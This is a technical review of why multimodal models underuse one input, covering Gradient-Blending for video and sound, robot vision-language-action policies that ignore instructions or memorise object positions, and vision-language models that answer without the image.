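The Gradient-Blending method puts a classifier on each stream's features and another on the fused features. Each classifier $k$ has its own loss $L_k$, and the network trains on the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k L_k$.

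The weights come from a short calculation. Suppose a step along the gradient of $L_k$ improves the loss on new data by $G_k$ and increases overfitting by an amount whose typical size is $O_k$. A weighted blend of the gradients then improves the loss on new data by $\sum_k w_kG_k$. If the classifiers' overfitting is uncorrelated, the expected square of the blend's overfitting is $\sum_k w_k^2O_k^2$. Minimising the second sum while holding the first fixed gives

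$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{G_k}{O_k^2}$$

where $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. Overfitting counts more heavily than generalisation because it enters as a square.

If one classifier has $G=1$ and $O=1$ and another has $G=0.5$ and $O=2$, their weights are 1 and 0.125 before normalisation and about 0.89 and 0.11 after it. The blend has a ratio of 0.97, slightly better than the first classifier's ratio of 1. Equal weights would give 1.49, which is worse than leaving the second classifier out. The weaker classifier can therefore help, but only with a small weight.

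If the classifiers overfit in the same way, the formula no longer holds, but Wang and colleagues point out that blending would then help little anyway. In informal checks, they found the correlations were often small.

For frames and sound on Kinetics, the weights were 0.63 for the frames, 0.01 for the sound and 0.36 for the joint classifier. With all three streams, the weights were 0.53 for optical flow and 0.33 for the frames, even though the frames were more accurate alone. The rule gives more weight to streams that overfit little, as well as to those that predict accurately.

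The offline version of Gradient-Blending estimates the weights once and reached 74.7% with frames and sound. The online version re-estimates them during training, after the first ten epochs and every five epochs from then on, and reached 75.8%, which is 3.2 points above the frames alone. With optical flow and sound, the offline version raised accuracy from 58.3% to 66.3%.

The method takes much more compute because it needs extra training runs to estimate the weights. For frames and sound, the offline version first trains a frames network, a sound network and a plain joint network, then trains the final one. The online version repeats this from each checkpoint, a few epochs at a time. Weights estimated on a quarter of Kinetics were close to those from the full set, so an engineer can avoid much of the extra compute by using a subset.

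### Relying on the wrong stream

When a network ignores a useful input, the remedy is to make it use that input more. That could make this failure worse, because the network is relying on patterns it memorised from the input. Gradient-Blending gave the sound-only classifier almost no weight, yet accuracy improved most on actions with a distinctive sound, such as clapping and laughing.

A robot experiment shows this kind of reliance more directly. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, to put a pen in a holder. The model received camera images and the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper. Every demonstration used a table 80 cm high.

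| Model's inputs | 80 cm table | 72 cm table | 90 cm table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and state | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Images and state, with the readings shifted to cancel the change in height | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Images only | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Correcting the state readings restored every success, so the model must have been relying on them. It had apparently learned where the gripper should go at one table height instead of locating the pen. With wider-angle cameras, the images-only model succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at 90 cm.

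The state input did no harm at the original height, and it can help when the test resembles the training data. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of giving the state to π0.5, a later model in the same series, on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. Average success was 54.6% without the state and 55.7% to 57.7% with it, although only the largest gain was statistically clear.

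*MER-DG* (2026) reports that, in kitchen videos, joint training made each encoder worse on a new domain but hardly changed accuracy on the original domain.

### What the Kinetics results leave open

The Kinetics results show that plain joint training can do worse than the best single stream, and that the joint networks overfitted more. The two inputs together could support better predictions, since Gradient-Blending reached 74.7% with the same frames and sound. It also beat the 74.1% scored by an artificial baseline that used the validation results to choose the best of the sound, frames and joint networks for each class.

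The accuracies don't show why the joint network did worse. Memorised sounds may have misled it on new videos, gradient starvation may have left its visual encoder less well trained, or both may have happened. Shuffling the soundtracks would test the first explanation, and a linear probe on the visual encoder would test the second.

The success of Gradient-Blending doesn't settle this either, because the method should counteract starvation as well as overfitting. It gives the visual encoder its own error signal, which the sound can't shrink. The failure of equal weights shows that the extra classifiers weren't enough by themselves, but hand-picked weights that favoured the frames might have worked about as well as the formula.

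The drop also depends on the data. On AudioSet, a collection of two million clips labelled by the sounds in them, plain joint training scored 0.402 in mean average precision, compared with 0.324 for sound alone and 0.188 for video alone. Gradient-Blending raised the joint score to 0.418. On the sports videos, it recovered what joint training had lost but ended just 0.1 points above the frames alone.

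### Pretrained encoders and larger datasets

Wang and colleagues had some evidence on pretrained encoders in their original experiments. With a visual encoder pretrained on a very large video collection, Gradient-Blending scored 83.3% on Kinetics, against 82.5% for the frames alone, but they report no result for plain joint training in that setting. On kitchen videos, where the visual encoder was also pretrained, adding sound with plain joint training lowered accuracy from 36.4% to 34.8% on objects and from 24.9% to 23.7% on complete actions, but raised it from 56.6% to 57.4% on verbs.

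Koloiarov, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues found the drop again more recently in *The Importance of Encoder Choice* (2026). They combined photographs with tabular data on seven classification tasks and kept the pretrained encoders frozen, so joint training couldn't have weakened them. Their fusion layer could also have matched the unimodal classifier exactly by blocking one input. Adding the weaker input still lowered accuracy on some tasks, including one about car crashes and one about pet adoption.

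Combining images with the table clearly helped on three of the seven tasks, but it helped less when the table encoder was better. When the table-only score was 0.1 higher, the advantage from adding images was about 0.06 smaller. Some of the apparent benefit of a second input may therefore come from a poor encoder for the first.

Adding inputs can help or hurt depending on the choice of encoder. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* used frozen encoders to classify styles of humour in 2,407 clips. Text alone gave 74.9%. Adding sound and video by early fusion gave 64.3% with one video encoder and 76.3% with another, although the two video encoders alone differed by less than four points. With so few clips, the fusion layers could easily overfit.

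Adding an input doesn't always hurt performance when the encoders are pretrained, even in specialised tasks. *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026) combined health records with chest X-rays, using large pretrained image encoders. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the records alone scored 75.7 and the X-rays alone scored 71.1. Two ways of combining them scored 77.6 and 83.3.

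Joint training can fail even on a large dataset. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) split ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, into three artificial streams with very unequal amounts of data. In the most unequal case, the encoder with the most data reached 2.6% accuracy inside a late-fusion network, compared with 74.4% for a network trained on that stream alone. The joint network's training loss had apparently fallen to zero before any of its encoders learned useful features.

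The problem also occurs on smaller datasets. *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025) reports that a unimodal model can still beat a jointly trained one. On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech, *BalanceBenchmark* found that both encoders did worse when trained jointly than when trained alone, with the larger drop for video.

Today's large video-and-sound models usually benefit from the sound. In *OmniPro* (2026), five such models all scored higher with both inputs than with either alone, and the gain over video alone ranged from 2.4 to 11.1 points. *SONIC-O1* (2026) also found gains, which were more consistent in larger models. Much of the benefit may come from speech, because *VideoOdyssey* (2026) found that current models largely fail to understand other sounds.

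Whether an added input lowers accuracy may depend on its form. In *OmniEval* (2025), MiniCPM-O 2.6 scored 41.1% on video alone, 27.8% with the soundtrack added, and 54.9% with subtitles instead of the soundtrack. The speech evidently contained useful information that the model couldn't use well as audio.

These tests remove the sound from a trained model, whereas Wang and colleagues trained separate networks with and without it. *OmniReasoning* (2026) comes closer to their method, because it compares Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, given video and sound, with the related Qwen3.5-Plus, given only video. The model with sound scored 4.9 to 15.8 points higher on four existing benchmarks, but the two models may differ in other ways.

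Learning from sound may also improve the visual encoder. In *MJEPA* (2026), adding a large set of videos with sound to the pretraining data raised accuracy on Kinetics from 80.6% to 84.7%, with only the frames as input at test time. The added videos also gave the encoder more frames to learn from, so the sound may not account for the whole gain.

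## When the training data make an input seem unnecessary

Training data can make an input look unnecessary even when it will matter later. This happens with robot policies called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Engineers usually build them by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model on demonstrations. The people who record these demonstrations often set up a scene for one task and repeat that task many times. The policy can then infer the task from the scene, so the instruction adds almost no information.

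### How little an instruction can be worth

Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. There are two ways to write the conditional mutual information between the action and the instruction:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v) = H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) = H(\ell\mid v) - H(\ell\mid v,a)$$

$H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. As with the soundtrack, this information is the most by which the extra input can lower the loss (here the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action). In the expression on the right, the subtracted term can't be negative, since it measures uncertainty about which of a set of sentences the instruction is. Dropping it gives the bound

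$$I(a;\ell\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the best vision-only policy with the best policy that also reads the instruction. If $H(\ell\mid v)$, the conditional entropy of the instruction given the visual input, is at most $\epsilon$, the vision-only policy's loss is higher by at most $\epsilon$.

Suppose that 1 scene in 20 allows two equally likely instructions and the others allow only one. The uncertainty about the instruction is 1 bit in the ambiguous scenes and 0 elsewhere, so $H(\ell\mid v) = 0.05$ bits. Using the instruction can therefore lower the average loss by at most 0.05 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction does the wrong task in half of the ambiguous scenes. On test data with the same mix, this lowers its success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, which an engineer could easily miss. In a kitchen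 where every scene allows two tasks, the same policy would fail half the time.

The gain can be even smaller because policies train on individual frames. Once the arm is clearly moving towards one of two objects, the image shows which task the demonstrator was doing. If that happens a fifth of the way through each demonstration, the gain falls from 0.05 bits to 0.01.

The bound limits how much a policy can gain by using the instruction, but it doesn't show that training will produce a policy that ignores it. Xu and colleagues draw that conclusion because the vision-only policy is simpler. *APT* (2026) repeats the bound and argues that gradient descent favours the vision-only solution when the action module starts from random weights, so it pretrains that module. Both arguments are plausible, but the error in ambiguous scenes stays large until the policy uses the instruction, so a network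 trained on enough of these scenes may well learn to use it. Many policies also minimise squared error instead of maximising log-probability. How much ignoring the instruction increases their error then depends on how far apart the two movements are, as well as on how often a scene is ambiguous.

Large robot datasets can create the same pattern by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) analysed Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many separate collections. Backgrounds and camera positions vary little within a collection and overlap little between collections, so the view is enough to identify the collection and therefore the likely tasks.

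Their simplest model has two collections of equal size that share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each collection, task and viewpoint are independent. The viewpoint then gives exactly one bit of information about the task, namely which collection it belongs to. Relative to the average of the two total uncertainties, this link is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of task and viewpoint within each collection. With a single task and viewpoint per collection, $C=0$ and the link is 1. With eight equally likely tasks and eight viewpoints in each, $C=12$ and the link is 0.25. More variety within each collection therefore dilutes the link, but the one bit remains. Using the same viewpoints equally often in both collections would remove it.

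Xing and colleagues saw the effect on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that always paired instruction C with viewpoint A and instruction D with viewpoint B. When they then paired instruction D with viewpoint A, the robot carried out instruction C.

### Earlier cases

Visual question answering had the same problem with the roles of image and text reversed. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2017) found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time in the original dataset, and rebalanced the dataset by pairing each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) rearranged the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. The accuracy of one attention-based model fell from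 about 52% to 25%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that some remedies did well on the rearranged data by exploiting how the test differed from training, so those scores were weak evidence of whether the models used the picture.

Hypothesis-only models in natural language inference are another case, although the full model in Srikanth and Rudinger's study mostly did use the premise.

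Imitation learners can predict the next action by copying the previous one, because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites a driving experiment in which access to past observations improved predictions of the expert's actions but cut the distance driven by nearly half. The robot that relied on its gripper readings instead of locating the pen is a recent example of a similar failure.

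Driving planners can make a similar mistake with the car's own speed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) noted that about 74% of nuScenes, a popular driving dataset, consists of driving straight ahead. A small network given only the car's state predicted the recorded path about as well as planners with cameras. In response, *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that leaves out scenes a very simple plan can handle. On that benchmark, camera-based planners clearly do better than one given only the car's state.

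### Training a robot policy without instructions

To measure how much the instruction contributes, *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same design with and without instructions. It used three sets of simulated tasks: RoboCasa, which has 24 kitchen tasks; LIBERO, which has four suites of tabletop tasks; and SimplerEnv, which tests policies trained on real recordings.

| Test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
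|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| SimplerEnv | near 0% | 55.2% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene is used for only one task, so a policy can do well from the image alone. The ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy that can't use the instruction has to guess among them. The 9.8% success rate on Goal is almost exactly the 10% expected from guessing.

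The small overall difference on RoboCasa averages out larger differences in opposite directions. On tasks that start with an object on a plate, the policy without instructions scored 42.0%, compared with 58.5% with them. On tasks that start with an object on a tray, it scored 44.8%, compared with 39.2% with them. Some of this variation is noise, since each task had only 50 trials.

Standard policies don't always collapse into vision-only ones, although Lian and colleagues describe them that way. In their table, the full model scored 97.4% on Goal, so it does use language where the training data make language necessary. It also scored 55.2% on SimplerEnv, where the vision-only policy almost always failed. On the data used to train for SimplerEnv, the vision-only policy's loss was 0.13 and the full model's was 0.08. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, but the difference evidently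 mattered once the robot had to act.

Like a hypothesis-only baseline, the comparison can't show whether the full policy ignores its instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the instructions from policies trained with them. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, down from 97.1%, and π0.5 in 51.7%, down from 96.9%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, success fell to about 10% for both. π0 fell from 94.2% to 18.5% overall, but this doesn't necessarily mean that π0 relies more on what instructions say. An empty instruction is an unusual input, and in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that π0.5 and another recent policy, GR00T N1.7, react strongly to empty instructions but comparatively little to instructions that name an object missing from the scene.

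A more realistic test gives the robot a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene. In Fang and colleagues' version, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. On one group of tasks, removing the original task's object raised the average success of three policies on the new instructions from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had therefore kept the policies from completing some requested tasks that they were able to do.

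### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce tries to make ignoring the instruction costly. It starts from the ratio between the probability of an action with the instruction and without it. Bayes' rule gives a second way to write this:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)} = \frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

The left side is 1 for a policy that ignores the instruction. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the scene and the action than from the scene alone. Averaging the logarithm of either side over the data gives $I(a;\ell\mid v)$.

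To estimate the two probabilities, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned action tokens to the vision-language model, and the module that produces movements receives only the model's output at those tokens. Each token can use information only from the tokens before it, so placing the action tokens between the image and the instruction gives a vision-only branch. Placing them after both gives the full policy, which is the only branch that runs on the robot. Both branches learn to predict the demonstrated movements, but a stop-gradient prevents the vision-only branch's action loss from changing the shared model. A third term rewards the model when the instruction is easier to predict from the image and the action tokens than from the image alone. Another stop-gradient prevents the model from increasing this reward by getting worse at predicting instructions from images.

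On SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and versions with some parts missing show where the gain came from.

| Version | Success on SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 55.2% |
| Ordinary policy that also learns to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Ordinary policy with action tokens | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without the ratio term | 61.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

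The ratio term accounted for 5.2 of the 11.3 points, and the action tokens and the second branch accounted for the rest. Tripling the weight of the ratio term brought success back down to 61.6%, so the result is sensitive to tuning.

It isn't clear that the ratio term works for the reason Lian and colleagues give. In the vision-only branch, the action tokens come before the instruction, so their state depends on the image alone. In principle, they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't already in the image. The term differs from the ratio in the derivation, though it may still improve the features.

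Lian and colleagues also report that LangForce is less certain than the ordinary policy when it predicts instructions from Goal scenes, at 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They take this to mean that LangForce keeps a proper level of uncertainty. But guessing evenly among the ten possible instructions would score only 2.3 nats for the whole instruction. Both models do much worse than that, so the higher figure isn't evidence of better judgement.

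The tests on a real robot are more persuasive, though small. The researchers collected demonstrations with four vegetables in the same scene, and LangForce then picked and placed the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary policy. With a block of a colour absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2. Success required both choosing the right object and handling it well, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from following instructions.

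### Following the instruction to the wrong place

High success on Goal shows that a policy uses the instruction, but not that it locates the named object. The objects in Goal stay in nearly the same places, so a policy could memorise ten movements and use the instruction to choose one. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that changes LIBERO's scenes and tasks, argues that scores above 90% on the original largely reflect this kind of memorisation.

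Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used two of its changes to find out what six policies had memorised. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows the robot's target even if it then drops the object.

The target-relocation test swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction the same. Five of the policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

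This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction led the robot there, because both point to the same place. The changed-instruction test separates them by keeping the scene the same while the instruction names a different object in it. That object is not where it was in the demonstrations of its own task. A policy that relies on the scene alone goes to the original task's target. A policy that uses the instruction to recall a place goes to where the newly named object was in those demonstrations, and a policy that finds the object in the image goes to the object.

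| Policy | Trials | Original task's place | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues call the behavior of OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA a scene shortcut, and that of the three π models an instruction shortcut. The π models clearly respond to language, but they fail because they rely on where the object used to be instead of detecting where it is now.

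The same bound explains why the data allow this. Let $g$ be the position of the requested object. If the object always stands in the same place in its demonstrations, the instruction nearly determines $g$, and

$$I(a;g\mid \ell) \le H(g\mid \ell) \approx 0$$

When a policy can choose the target either by following the instruction or by recognising the scene, it gains almost nothing from using the instruction and also locating the object in the image. Training on such data needn't teach the policy to combine the two inputs.

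Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, found the same kind of retrieval when they ran π0.5 in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of the trials, it carried out the original task, another task from the demonstrations or a mixture of the two. In 27%, it at least approximately followed the changed requirement, and the other 4% ended without a coherent movement. In nine trials, they swapped the objects and then shifted the one that now stood in the requested object's old place. Each time, the robot adjusted its path to reach the shifted object, although the instruction named a different one. So the policy still used the cameras to guide its movement, but not to choose the target.

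They also replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to produce actions with a state computed from another task's image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, and in none of the trials without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, perhaps because the replacement also removed its current view of the scene.

A flaw in how people run LIBERO-PRO makes some published results on changed tasks unreliable. As Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA*, the benchmark's usual software takes the instruction from a file name that doesn't change with the task, so it can give a policy the old instruction and score it on the new task. π0.5 succeeds in about 1% of changed tasks on the public leaderboard, but in 26% in a separate evaluation that gave it the new instructions. Chen and colleagues corrected for this flaw and still found that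 success on changed tasks was at least 42 points lower than on the original ones.

### Masking the routes from instruction to action

π0.5 sometimes reached the moved object, which suggests that it could still locate objects by name. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much attention the words for an object paid to each part of the image. In π0.5, the attention moved with the object, even though the arm usually went to the old place. In π0, it didn't.

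They then looked at how the instruction influences π0.5's movements. The action tokens can get information from the instruction directly, by attending to it, or indirectly, by attending to image tokens that have attended to it. The researchers blocked each route by masking the relevant attention throughout the network, leaving the image and the instruction unchanged. They repeated the target-relocation test and excluded reaches that a remembered location could explain, which reduced the unmodified policy's count from 42 to 29.

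| Blocked route | Reached the moved object, of 200 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Instruction to image | 0 |
| Instruction to action | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

The route through the image therefore helps the robot find the object, while the direct route tends to send it to the remembered place. With the direct route blocked, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. Ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict, because both routes lead to the same place when the object hasn't moved.

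This matters for remedies that simply strengthen the effect of language. Fang and colleagues propose computing the movement with and without the instruction and then exaggerating the difference:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}), \qquad \omega > 1$$

This raised π0.5's success on their new instructions in familiar scenes from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained vision-only policy supplied $a_{\text{without}}$. But the difference contains the effects of both routes. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' relocation tests, the method reduced how often π0.5 reached the moved object from 62.6% to 61.1% across three LIBERO suites.

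Their own method strengthens the route through the image and removes the direct route's effect. Without further training, it raised success on the Object suite with moved targets from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. It didn't help when the model's attention showed little preference for the named object, as with the barbecue sauce.

### Changing the data

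If the scene gives away the task, one remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. LIBERO Goal shows that this makes a policy use the instruction, and Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more ambiguous scenes for this reason, calling it the fundamental solution. The instruction shortcut shows that the objects' positions also have to vary between scenes, so that the same instruction requires different movements.

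Chen and colleagues built such pairs from existing LIBERO demonstrations. They mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded movement to match, replayed it in the simulator and kept the new demonstration if it succeeded. On tests with exchanged objects, adding the new data raised average success over the four suites from 36% to 56%, and putting both members of a pair in the same training step raised it to 59%. On changed tasks, the two changes together raised average success from 21% to 28%.

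More of the original data didn't have this effect. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations from a quarter of the set to all of it, success rates with exchanged objects or changed tasks all stayed at least 34 points below the rate on the original tasks. The comparison on a real robot was the clearest because it used 400 demonstrations throughout. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions when all the demonstrations used a single layout, and in 30 when they were spread over four layouts. Training on pairs raised this to 35.

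A counterfactual pair can also hurt performance if the policy can't tell its two scenes apart. Chen and colleagues' first attempt on the Object suite mirrored scenes from front to back. This left the most prominent landmarks in similar parts of the image, so the picture barely changed even though the required movement did. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, solved the problem.

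Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 demonstrations in which almost every object and piece of furniture had a new position. They also varied the rooms, the table surfaces and the wording of the instructions. Their policy, RageVLA, receives an explicit list of objects and positions from a separate vision module. It succeeded an average of 55% of the time across tests with moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 on the leaderboard, although the flaw in instruction delivery probably exaggerates the difference. Shuffling the positions in the list reduced RageVLA's success rate in the original scenes from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it had not simply memorised the usual movements.

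These results don't show how much the varied data contributed, because Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the data and the object list separately. The vision module also learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator, which a real robot wouldn't have. RageVLA did worst relative to other policies when the objects' appearance changed, the one factor the generated data didn't vary.

Rebalancing the answers in visual question answering works on the same principle as these pairs. When two similar pictures have different answers to the same question, a model needs the picture to answer correctly, just as it needs to look at the layout when the same instruction requires different movements in two layouts. However, rebalancing removes only the regularities that its designers thought of, and a model can still exploit others.

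### What a new training objective can't add

Suppose that in every demonstration the bowl is on the left and the robot moves left. The rules "go to the bowl" and "go left" then predict the same movement in every example, so any loss that depends only on the policy's predictions for those examples gives both rules the same score. LangForce's likelihood ratio has the same limitation. If the scene determines the instruction in all the data, $I(a;\ell\mid v)$ is zero, and no policy that reproduces the demonstrations can raise the average logarithm of the ratio above zero.

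The same limit also applies to Xu and colleagues' two-stage method, which trains a vision-only policy, freezes it and then adds the instruction. Only the instruction can then lower the loss further, but it can't bring the loss more than $H(\ell\mid v)$ bits below that of the best vision-only policy. Xu and colleagues therefore advise training the language stage on sufficiently varied instructions.

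A change to the training method can still help by affecting which of the equally good rules a policy learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. Some policies followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, but SmolVLA never did. When its vision-language model was replaced with the one inside π0, it relied strongly on the shortcut. The data were identical, so the difference must come from the model and its pretraining.

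Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, trains a small classifier to predict the task from the visual features, while training the visual part of the network to make that prediction harder. The visual cue then keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction a more stable indicator of the task. They report that this often eliminates the visual shortcut. It presumably works because the pretrained model can already interpret the instructions well enough to use them once the easier visual cue becomes unreliable.

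A policy that attends to language can still fail to find the right object. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, the policy from *APT* reached the requested object more often than π0.5 when the instruction changed (50.1% vs. 44.6%), but less often when the object moved (54.9% vs. 62.6%).

Even a policy trained on counterfactual pairs learns only the distinctions those pairs contain. Every instruction in LIBERO's Spatial suite is about moving a bowl, and the scenes Chen and colleagues added changed where objects stood but not which object the robot had to pick up. When they asked for a new destination, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29 of 30, but it still picked up the bowl when they asked for a different object.

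## Vision-language models that answer without using the image

Most of these robot policies are built on vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. These models can also ignore one of their inputs, and most research on the problem studies cases where they ignore the image.

Saying that a model "doesn't look at the image" can mean that the text of a benchmark's questions gives away the answers, that the model describes a picture nobody supplied, or that it neglects a picture it was given. Each can happen without the others. For example, a model that reads every picture perfectly could still invent one when an upload fails, because its training never included a missing picture.

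### How the picture reaches the language model

Engineers usually build a vision-language model from a vision encoder and a language model already trained on a very large amount of text. The encoder turns patches of the picture into feature vectors. A small network called the projector converts these into image tokens, vectors that the language model can process alongside words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes visual question answering as the usual task for training the combined model.

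The language model can often guess an answer before it has learned to use pictures. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers and the language model already gives the right one a probability of 0.8. The error on that answer is −0.2, compared with −0.9 for a network that starts by giving all ten equal probability. Other factors being equal, the projector's gradient is 4.5 times smaller from the start. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) proposes this form of gradient starvation as a reason models ignore pictures. The language model can still learn to use the picture from questions it guesses wrong.

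### Describing a picture that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and gave them to models with no picture attached. They call this test Phantom-0. One question asks what type of fracture is visible "in this chest X-ray". They count a response as a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture is missing.

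The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions like those common in benchmark prompts, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from absent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types. It named a disease much more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. If an image failed to upload, the model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis.

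Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap with the pictures that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing) = \int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $\varnothing$ the missing picture and $\hat p(v\mid q)$ how likely each picture $v$ is for that question. Many pictures in medical image collections show something wrong, which would explain the bias towards disease. However, the averaging is an assumption, and nobody has observed a model doing it.

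How often models answer as if they had seen a missing image depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when the images were removed from a set of questions about charts, the older o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Phantom-0 used different questions and prompts, so its result for GPT-5 doesn't contradict this one.

Some models often answer "unknown" when the picture is noisy but never when it is missing. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, gave seven models an "unknown" option. With no picture, six never chose it and the other chose it 11% of the time. When the picture was three-quarters noise, two of those six chose it about 80% of the time.

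Newer models also have trouble judging what a missing input would change. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from only the plot summary or only the poster, and predict what it would answer with both. In the median setting for this task, adding the other input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases. The median rate of predicted changes was no higher than 9.6% on any of the four tasks.

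The size of that gap depends partly on the method. A list of genres counted as changed if even one genre differed. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the current answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that hint for two of the models raised their median rate of predicted changes on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. The changed answers show that the models respond to the second input when they get it.

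### Benchmarks that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, but this includes answers that were right by chance. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert medical questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, or two thirds of its usual accuracy. Guessing would give 20%, so the text raised the score about 24 points above chance and the images added another 22.

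To test how well text alone could predict the answers, the researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters on ReXVQA, a collection of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared, and it outscored radiologists by more than ten percent on average. This isn't a fair comparison of medical skill, because the model had trained on more than half a million questions from the same collection, but it does show that the questions contain patterns that predict the answers.

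Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. This method probably misses some, because GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when told to guess than when given the same questions with no mention of the missing picture. Asadi and colleagues think that the model uses hidden patterns only when it behaves as though a picture were there. A simpler possibility is that being told to guess makes it reason less carefully.

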